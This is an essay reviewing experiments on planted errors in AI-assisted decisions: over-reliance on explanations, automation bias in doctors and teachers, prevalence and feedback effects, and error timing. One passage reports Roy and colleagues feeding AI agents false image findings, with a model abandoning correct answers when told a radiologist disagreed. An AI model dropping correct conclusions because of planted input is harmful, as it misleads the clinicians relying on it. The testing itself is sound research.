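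Some justifications consist of smaller verdicts, each based on part of the evidence. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. These participants accepted more correct verdicts but rejected only 35.8% of wrong ones, compared with 41.9% without the smaller verdicts (p = 0.040). The effect appeared when the two smaller verdicts agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. A planted error may therefore be harder to catch when its justification has several agreeing parts than when it gives a single reason.

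Palod and colleagues also tested giving people reasons both for and against the model's answer. People then accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. The figures don't support as sharp a contrast as the researchers draw when they conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong, and that other reasons merely persuaded them. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75.0% of correct answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same as with two-sided reasons. People who saw no reasons accepted 54.2% of wrong answers, so two-sided reasons lowered that rate by only about seven percentage points.

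A wrong verdict can come with a justification that describes the case correctly and may even reveal the mistake. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients, and most of the radiologists had advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors as they were and classified its diagnoses and explanations separately as correct or incorrect.

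With the list of five, radiologists followed a wrong leading diagnosis 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% when it was incorrect. With the plain format, they did so 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, respectively. This suggests that incorrect explanations make errors more convincing, but the comparison involves different patients, and GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong for only seven patients in the list format and five in the plain one.

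Spitzer and colleagues favour step-by-step reasoning, which raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 over the plain format. They argue that it helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with such reasoning, about the same as in the plain format. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of patients against 75%). When the researchers kept only patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The step-by-step explanations were also about three times as long as the plain output, and the study did not match their lengths.

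Researchers can also falsify only the explanation and leave the output unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors saw a model's recommended insulin dose with a faulty explanation. The researchers shuffled the factors and their supposed contributions to the dose, and experts checked that no result matched a plausible clinical situation. The test therefore shows whether nonsensical explanations influence doctors. Testing how doctors respond to believable false explanations would require keeping the plausible ones.

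### Whether reasons increase over-reliance

Researchers disagree about whether explanations make people accept more wrong outputs, which they call over-reliance. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

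One view is that even unsound reasons persuade people. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance fell when the model cited sources or when its wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. Participants opened the sources only 22–28% of the time, according to Warren and colleagues, so the citations may have helped mainly by making good answers more credible.

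The opposing view is that people ignore explanations that save them no work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, but on hard ones, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money.

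Fok and Weld make a similar argument and compare it with 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. They judged that it did not in the other 24, and 21 of those showed no such advantage. In the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld fitted their argument to results already published, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

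Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a highlighted path can prove the answer. A reason for flagging a post may only summarise the evidence, and reviewers may read it instead of the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of participants without written reasons opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those given reasons for the verdict. Those given reasons did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because one document was often enough to judge the verdict. If a false reason left out what the unopened document said, they could miss the error.

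To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary how much work a reason saves while keeping its wording the same. They could give reviewers correct and wrong flags on either a short post or a 200-message conversation. One group would see no reason, another a reason, and a third the same reason with a link to the message it describes. For wrong flags, the message described would be harmless.

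If easier checking reduces over-reliance, the link should lower acceptance of wrong flags in long conversations and make little difference for short posts. If reasons mainly persuade, people should accept more wrong flags with a reason than without one, even when the reason has a link. If both effects are real, a reason without a link would raise acceptance and adding the link would bring it back down. The researchers should also record which messages people open.

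*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two influences differently, by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages. If reviewers answer after each stage, researchers can see which one changed their minds, but the reviewers may become attached to their earlier answers. Randomly assigning reviewers to separate groups avoids that problem but requires more people. Even if all the judgments were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 64% would require about 2,300 judgments of wrong outputs in each group, compared with the 480 that Mishra and colleagues had.

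## When a mistake can be blamed on the machine

A false but plausible reason can mislead a reviewer whether a machine or a colleague wrote it. Even so, researchers often describe the mistakes that follow a planted error as automation bias, which implies that people deferred because the output was automated. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Reviewers saw a wrong output from an automated system.
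2. They made more mistakes than a comparison group.
3. The groups differed only in the output they saw, so the wrong output caused the extra mistakes.
4. The reviewers would have given the same output less weight if it had come from a person.
5. They therefore showed automation bias.

Randomly assigning people to the groups can justify the third step. The fourth is a separate claim that most experiments don't test. Whether an experiment can test it depends on the comparison group.

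### Four comparisons

The platform reviewers in the earlier example flagged 20% of harmless posts when they worked alone, 10% when the classifier had correctly cleared the post, and 35% when it had wrongly flagged it. Suppose another group sees the same wrong flags attributed to a human moderator and flags 31%. Suppose also that reviewers answer once before seeing the classifier's flag and again afterward. Of every 100 reviewers, 80 are right at first, and 15 of those 80 switch to the wrong answer after seeing the flag, while none switch from wrong to right.

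| Wrong flag compared with | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 35% − 20% = 15 points | The harm done by the wrong flag |
| Correct output | 35% − 10% = 25 points | That harm, plus the lost benefit of a correct all-clear |
| The reviewer's own earlier answer | 15 ÷ 80 = 19% | How often people gave up a correct answer |
| The same wrong flag credited to a person | 35% − 31% = 4 points | The extra influence of the machine's name |

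A researcher could report any of these as the size of the automation bias, but only the last depends on the source being a machine.

Jabbour and colleagues found that a biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial published with the study that attributes such errors to automation bias and predicts that time pressure will make them worse. But the study did not test whether the same predictions from a human consultant would have misled clinicians just as often.

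The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, compared wrong suggestions with correct ones. The gap of up to 60 points in accuracy therefore combines the harm from the wrong suggestions with the help from the correct ones.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot study in which general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI results. When the results were wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Comparing the same doctors before and after removes differences in skill between groups, but, as in the pathology study, some may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI.

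In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided and 82.6% of the time with a language model. When the model contradicted a correct answer, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. The adviser was a machine in both cases, so that cannot explain the difference. The questions with supporting citations may have differed in other ways, but the physicians were probably responding at least partly to the apparent evidence.

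The evidence is mixed on whether answering first makes people less likely to defer. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before judging for themselves. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, the breast radiologists who saw altered grades showed almost no difference of this kind.

Fewer experiments credit the same advice to a machine and to a person. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds 13 studies that separated results for correct and incorrect AI advice, but cites only three that compared acceptance of AI and human advice.

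Such experiments must also change only the name. Roy and colleagues gave AI agents false findings about medical images, either as the output of an analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5, the newest model they tested, gave up its correct answer in one of 13 cases with the tool and ten of 13 with the radiologist's sentence. However, the agent received the tool's finding as structured data and only if it called the tool, while it received the sentence without asking. Roy and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gap to the radiologist's name. To separate the explanations, they propose also testing a machine's finding delivered as a sentence and a radiologist's finding retrieved through the tool.

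### Altered ChatGPT advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, along with conventional references, but did not have to.

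Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of them. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top choice, and for the next steps they proposed. A doctor could therefore name the right disease and still lose points for poor evidence or the wrong test.

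| | Error-free advice | Altered advice | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two averages, while the adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that also allows for other differences. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily make one group more capable than the other. For example, if the physicians who received altered advice would otherwise have scored 2.4 points higher than the control group, the raw gap of 11.6 points would understate a 14-point loss.

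Researchers also have some freedom in choosing what to adjust for, and their choices affect the result. The AEA RCT Registry entry does not make the analysis plan public, so it doesn't show whether they chose the adjustments in advance. But the raw gap is also large, and both figures support the conclusion that altered advice lowered scores.

Both figures probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If the scores cover all six vignettes and the errors affected only the three altered ones, the adjusted loss on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the other participants, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the altered vignettes. These estimates are rough, because physicians who noticed an error may also have become suspicious of correct advice.

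### Does the trial show automation bias?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations lowered performance by causing automation bias. In the trial's public record, the difference in scores between the groups also serves as a measure of that bias.

The comparison group received correct advice, so the raw gap between the groups may overstate the harm from the errors. Suppose the physicians would have scored 79% without ChatGPT. Correct advice would then have raised scores by about six points and altered advice would have lowered them by about six, so only half of the raw gap would be harm from the errors. A physician who recognised all three errors and worked out those cases alone would still have had less help than someone in the control group, and might have scored lower even without deferring to ChatGPT.

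Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a different objection, which would apply even if the trial had included a group without advice. They argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the trial does not isolate an effect of the machine. A misleading referral letter or a senior colleague's mistaken opinion might have lowered the scores just as much. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third group that received the same altered recommendations under a doctor's name.

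It makes no difference to a misdiagnosed patient whether the doctor would have believed the same advice from a colleague. The trial is still good evidence that errors in ChatGPT's advice can worsen the decisions of doctors trained to evaluate it. It cannot show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had received it.

The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. If doctors trust ChatGPT because it is a machine, teaching them about its failures may help. But if they would follow any fluent and plausible recommendation, a warning about AI leaves most of the problem unsolved, and they may need more time or a better way to check advice from any source.

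A 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians tested a behavioural nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. If doctors made fewer mistakes on altered recommendations, the nudge might have improved their judgment, or it might only have made them more suspicious. If it led them to reject an extra 20% of wrong recommendations and an extra 20% of correct ones, the gains and losses would cancel out in an experiment where half the recommendations were wrong. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, doctors would reject 19 additional correct recommendations for every additional error they caught.

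### The same grade from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested the step that the physicians' trial left unresolved. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others read that an algorithmic grading system had given it. The grade was always wrong, and each teacher saw only one exercise.

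The exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list showing which were correct. Four were correct in the harsh version, so the fair grade was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either version.

| | Average distance from fair grade, colleague | Average distance from fair grade, AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
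|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient grade | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. It grew to 0.26 when Goulas and colleagues compared teachers within the same subject area and county, and to 0.30 when they also controlled for characteristics such as age, education and usual leniency. They describe the remaining error as 22% larger under the AI's name, which is the 0.30 difference divided by the average under the colleague's name.

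This is evidence of a small machine effect. When the harsh grade carried a colleague's name, teachers' own grades were already almost 1.4 points away from the fair grade, and the AI's name added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. If the researchers had compared the harsh AI grade only with a correct grade, they might have attributed the whole difference to automation.

Deference to the suggested grade may not explain all of that distance. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may disagree that four correct answers out of five deserve an 8. Others may be reluctant to give any student a 2, which could explain why teachers were further from the fair grade in the lenient version. The comparison between the AI and the colleague is more reliable, because random assignment should have split such teachers about equally between the two groups.

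A harsh grade resembles a false positive because it penalises faults that the work doesn't have, while a lenient one resembles a false negative. Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on the direction of its error. They report a statistically significant difference between the two versions, but the separate estimate for lenient grades has such a wide interval that the AI's name might have had as large an effect there as it did on harsh grades, or an effect in the opposite direction.

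Their explanation of the harsh result is also doubtful. They argue that teachers left the AI's harsh grade in place because they considered the AI more able and more responsible, and they estimate that ability accounts for 73% of the effect and responsibility for 47%. These shares come from separate analyses and add up to more than the whole effect. Teachers also answered the questions about ability and responsibility after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Above all, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, so naming the AI as the grader can hardly have worked by making the grader seem more able. Perhaps teachers suspected a strict colleague of unfairness but assumed that a machine had applied the rules evenly, although the experiment did not test this.

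### When the name made no clear difference

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021), with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. The advice was wrong for two cases chosen at random, and the researchers supplied plausible findings to support the wrong diagnoses. Six other radiologists had helped check that all the advice was believable.

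People had written all the advice, but half of the physicians were told that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and half that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing as well as experts in the field. Each physician saw only one source, because someone who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their opinions about AI.

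Compared with correct advice, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. The name attached to the advice made no significant difference in either group (p = 0.183 for radiologists and 0.081 for the others). About 28% of the radiologists followed both pieces of wrong advice they received, and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% followed both and 17% rejected both.

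The accuracy figures measure agreement with the advice. Physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis received credit even if their own diagnosis was also wrong, so physicians' true accuracy with wrong advice may have been lower. Gaube and colleagues also had no group without advice and could not show how many of these patients the physicians would have misdiagnosed alone.

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI (p = 0.001), but they were not significantly less likely to follow it. The other physicians' ratings did not clearly differ by source. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that radiologists were less likely to be misled by an AI's mistakes than by a colleague's.

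*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought an AI or a specialist had written them.

The teachers' results don't necessarily contradict those of Gaube and colleagues. Teachers left more of the three-point harsh error uncorrected under the AI's name than under the colleague's, by about a tenth of the error. If the AI's name had made radiologists follow wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, Gaube and colleagues would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Their estimates are consistent with a physician's odds of rejecting wrong advice being twice as high under one name as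 under the other. Their results are good evidence that physicians follow wrong advice from either source, but weaker evidence that the source makes no difference.

The two experiments also gave people different information. The physicians read that the machine and the radiologist were equally good, while the teachers had to rely on their own assumptions about an algorithm and a colleague. A person who follows a machine more often because it has a better record may be weighing the evidence correctly, even when the machine is wrong in a particular case. To separate this from a preference for machines, researchers could present the same wrong output as coming from either a machine or a person, each with either a strong or a weak accuracy record. If people still followed the machine more often when the records were equal, the result would come much closer to meeting the definition of automation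 bias.

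## How many errors to plant, and when

All of these comparisons need enough planted errors to give a precise result. But reviewers who meet many errors may come to expect them and check more carefully than they do at work, in which case the result would not describe their normal behaviour.

### The precision of a catch rate

If the true catch rate is p and reviewers make n independent judgments of planted errors, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The table shows the results for a catch rate of 65%. The last column gives the number of cleared posts that reviewers would have to check if 1% of them were planted errors.

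| Planted errors | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval | Cleared posts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 44–86% | 2,000 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 52–78% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 56–74% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 60–70% | 40,000 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many errors. Comparing two groups takes more errors than estimating a single catch rate. If each group judges 100 errors, the difference between their catch rates has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it must be at least about 13 points to be statistically significant.

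These figures are optimistic, because judgments are rarely independent. Some reviewers are more careful than others, so five judgments by one person provide less information than five by different people. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each reviewer judges and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. If ρ is 0.2, then 100 judgments from 20 reviewers are equivalent to about 56 independent ones, and 100 from five reviewers to only about 21. A score for an individual reviewer therefore needs far more errors per person than a score for a team. Judgments made close together may also be correlated. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* reports that recent images influenced how people assessed the next one, even with feedback.

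*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the classifier's, so studies that count only changed answers need even more planted errors. If reviewers working alone would misjudge 20% of the planted cases, such a study needs 125 planted errors to get 100 useful ones.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The cheapest way to collect more judgments of errors is to make errors more common. But "the error rate" of a study can mean several things, and raising one rate usually alters others:

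- Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly positive.
- The rate of errors among outputs is the share of all the classifier's verdicts that are wrong.
- The rate of errors among flags, or among all-clears, is the share of that one kind of verdict that is wrong.

The table applies these definitions to the platform's 10,000 posts. The middle three rows each add 100 planted errors in a different way.

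| | Prevalence | Wrong outputs | Wrong flags | Wrong all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 2% | 3.1% | 62% | 0.2% |
| Swap 100 true negatives for harmful posts marked clear | 3% | 4.1% | 62% | 1.3% |
| Remove the flags from 100 true positives | 2% | 4.1% | 79% | 1.2% |
| Add flags to 100 true negatives | 2% | 4.1% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Raise prevalence to 50% and leave the classifier alone | 50% | 6.5% | 3% | 9.3% |

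All three ways of planting errors make 4.1% of outputs wrong, but they give reviewers different experiences. Removing flags keeps prevalence at 2% but makes the remaining flags less trustworthy. In the last row, the researcher has falsified nothing, but flags are now almost always right instead of mostly wrong. Reviewers in such a study would be sensible to accept nearly every flag, and they might still reject most flags at work.

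*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, and commercial AI software with a threshold suited to ordinary screening. In this set, 5% of the software's flags and 24% of its all-clears were wrong. If the software detected the same share of cancers and cleared the same share of healthy women at a prevalence of 0.5%, about 92% of its flags would be wrong, but only one in 600 of its all-clears would be.

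### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people needed much more evidence before they reported a rare target (a shift in criterion), but found no reliable change in sensitivity (d′). Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

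People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports eye-tracking evidence that people then look at fewer objects, take longer to look at the target, and are less likely to recognise it when they do. An experimenter who makes errors common could therefore make reviewers both more diligent and more ready to object.

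The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital's screening service. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Each case was read by one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

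The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the sessions. But they are unlikely to have tried less hard in the first session, when the patients seemed real. Their false positives also rose from 20% to 27% in the experimental session, as expected if their criterion had shifted, though this difference was not statistically significant.

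Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists read a set of mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. Two radiologists read each image, and they discussed any that either had flagged. The radiologists did not know how many of the women had cancer. The table compares their decisions with those made when the women were originally screened.

| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women passed |
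|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists in the study gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall women. That probably explains part of the difference. But if only their criterion had shifted, d′ would have stayed the same, and these figures imply that it fell from about 2.4 in the original screening to 1.3 in the study without AI. The original readers were different people who also had patients' histories and earlier images.

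With AI, the radiologists' performance moved closer to that of the software, which on its own flagged 69% of cancers and passed 96% of healthy women. They missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Their d′ rose to about 1.75, so the software seems to have helped them tell women with cancer from healthy women, as well as making them less ready to recall anyone. However, the session with AI always came second, as in the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers.

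### Why reweighting does not restore normal behaviour

If a study makes errors more common than they are at work, researchers can reweight the results afterwards by combining those for each kind of case in the proportions found at work. This corrects the mix of cases, but it assumes that people would have treated each case the same way at the normal error rate.

Suppose a hospital used the 12% miss rate from the experimental session to predict results for 10,000 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer. It would expect radiologists to miss 12 cancers, but radiologists would miss 30 at the rate Evans and colleagues measured in the clinic. The cancers were the same in both settings, so adjusting for their type or difficulty could not have corrected the prediction.

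Reweighting can give impossible results. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, AI reduced unnecessary recalls by 19 percentage points. Among 10,000 women at a prevalence of 0.5%, that reduction would spare nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall. But the original screeners had recalled fewer than 2% of the healthy women in the sample. At that rate, only about 160 of the 10,000 would have been recalled unnecessarily.

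The same problem affects scores that combine responses to right and wrong outputs. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, largely because the AI was usually right. A researcher can recalculate the result for an AI that is wrong half the time, but people who saw that many errors might well override it more often.

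### What feedback teaches reviewers

Planted errors can change behaviour more if reviewers learn afterwards which answers were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed judgments of skin lesions from 803 users of a medical labelling app. Users judged images in blocks of 80, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanoma, with or without feedback after each answer. People became less ready to call a lesion melanoma after a 20% block with feedback, and more ready after a 50% block with feedback. The shift lasted throughout the next block and did not visibly fade even when people took a long break between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

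Wolfe's explanation is that people try to correct whichever mistake they hear about most. Suppose someone misjudges a quarter of the melanomas and a quarter of the harmless moles. At 20% prevalence, a block of 80 contains 16 melanomas and 64 moles, so this person hears about four misses and 16 false alarms. They seem to be raising the alarm too often, so they become more reluctant to call a spot melanoma. At 50% prevalence, they hear about ten mistakes of each kind.

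Some platforms give such feedback constantly, because they mix known-answer items into the work to train and score people. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested how these items affect the rest of the work. They had 290 people look for cancerous cells, called blasts, in images of white blood cells. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts in every group. The other third were known-answer images, and 20% or 50% of these showed blasts, depending on the group.

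With 20% blasts among the known-answer images, people missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. With 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer. The known-answer images changed how people judged work that was otherwise the same. But the 50% mix also raised the share of blasts across the whole task from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may not account for the entire shift. Prizes depended only on the known-answer images, which gave people another reason to adapt to them.

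Asking more people does not necessarily cancel out a shift they share. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which only 10% of the images showed blasts, and individuals missed 51% of those on average. A majority vote among seven people missed even more, because the typical voter was more likely to miss a blast than to spot it.

None of these participants saw a classifier's output, but the results apply fairly directly to planted errors. If a researcher plants only false negatives and reveals each one afterwards, reviewers learn from every correction that they should have objected. They are likely to catch more of the later errors but also reject more correct all-clears. To measure normal behaviour, the researcher should withhold feedback until the study ends, unless reviewers normally receive it. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer items, one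 for measurement at the real prevalence and one for training at whatever prevalence best counteracts people's bias.

### First errors and clusters

The position of an error in the sequence can matter as much as the overall error rate. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a "first failure effect", the idea that the first failure people experience strongly influences how they later deal with a system. Each reviewer sees a first error only once, so measuring the catch rate for first errors with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 reviewers, however many cases each one reads.

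In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, an assisted-driving system failed at the end of the last of several drives. Of the 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, and two hit an obstacle. The long reliable run before the failure may have slowed their reactions, but showing this would require comparable drivers who experienced the same failure on their first drive.

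Clusters briefly create a high error rate. Wolfe describes an earlier experiment in which prevalence changed smoothly over 1,000 trials. People's criterion followed with a delay, as if they were judging by the last two or three dozen trials. Three planted errors among 30 all-clears make a local rate of 10%, even if the overall rate is 1%. Random planting often produces clusters too. When a researcher plants errors at random in 1% of items, there is a 26% chance that another will appear within 30 items of the last one.

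Random placement is safer than even spacing, which would prevent clusters of errors but could let reviewers who noticed the pattern relax after each catch. The researcher would need to record how many items have passed since the previous error and whether the reviewer caught it, because an unnoticed error is unlikely to put anyone on guard.

People may not stay vigilant for long after they notice a failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use an automated car in a simulator while they watched videos. The car swerved into the next lane twice, either early or late in a drive of about 15 minutes. People who had the early swerves watched the road more after the first one, but by the end of the drive they watched it no more than at the beginning. Their trust also recovered, though more gradually than it had fallen. A cluster of errors might therefore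 raise the catch rate for only a few minutes, and an average for the whole session would then misstate the rate both during those minutes and outside them.

### Errors at the start or the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested timing in an online experiment with 364 people. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw a classifier's verdicts on 14 images. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false positive, which came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. The false positive was either severe or mild, as rated by an earlier group. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

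Average trust was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. A severe mistake on the last image produced the lowest rating, 2.72, compared with 3.35 for a mild one in the same position. After correction for multiple comparisons, only differences in the military scenario remained significant.

The evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other is weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis included the groups that saw no mistake, for whom severity had no meaning. Without those groups, the effects of severity (p = 0.043) and timing (p = 0.047) were only just significant, and their interaction was not significant (p = 0.08). Freel and colleagues also did not find a significant overall difference between the military and social media scenarios.

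The experiment also measured trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is behaviour. People can trust a system less and still follow it. The radiologists, for example, rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it. When the mistake is on the last image, people see no later verdicts on which their reliance could change.

Ebinger and colleagues argue that earlier research may have exaggerated the effect of late errors by asking about trust only at the end, when those errors were fresher in people's minds. They asked about trust eight times during each drive and compared the ratings just before and just after a failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The participants had also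 completed two earlier drives, one with slight swerves, so even the early failure was not entirely new to them.

For a study of catch rates, the simplest precaution is to randomise where the errors appear for each reviewer separately. If the errors always come at the end, the researcher cannot tell whether reviewers missed them because they were tired or because the classifier had been right for so long.

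### Working down to the real rate

Researchers can also plant errors at several rates and estimate what would happen at the real error rate. Suppose they assign reviewers to four groups, each group judges 100 false negatives, and they obtain these results.

| Planted errors among all-clears | All-clears to check | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,250 | 77% |
| 4% | 2,500 | 71% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 65% |
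| 1% | 10,000 | 59% |

The study needs 18,750 judgments, whereas observing 100 errors at the platform's natural rate of 0.21% would take nearly 48,000. But its estimate of the catch rate at the natural rate depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. The catch rate falls by six percentage points each time the error rate halves, and if this continues, it will be about 45% at the natural rate. A straight line fitted to the same four results predicts about 60%. The line passes within 2.5 percentage points of every result, and each result has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the data are too imprecise to determine which prediction is better.

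Earlier research is of little help in choosing. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence, but most of their low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. Researchers should therefore report the range of predictions and make the lowest planting rate as low as is practical.

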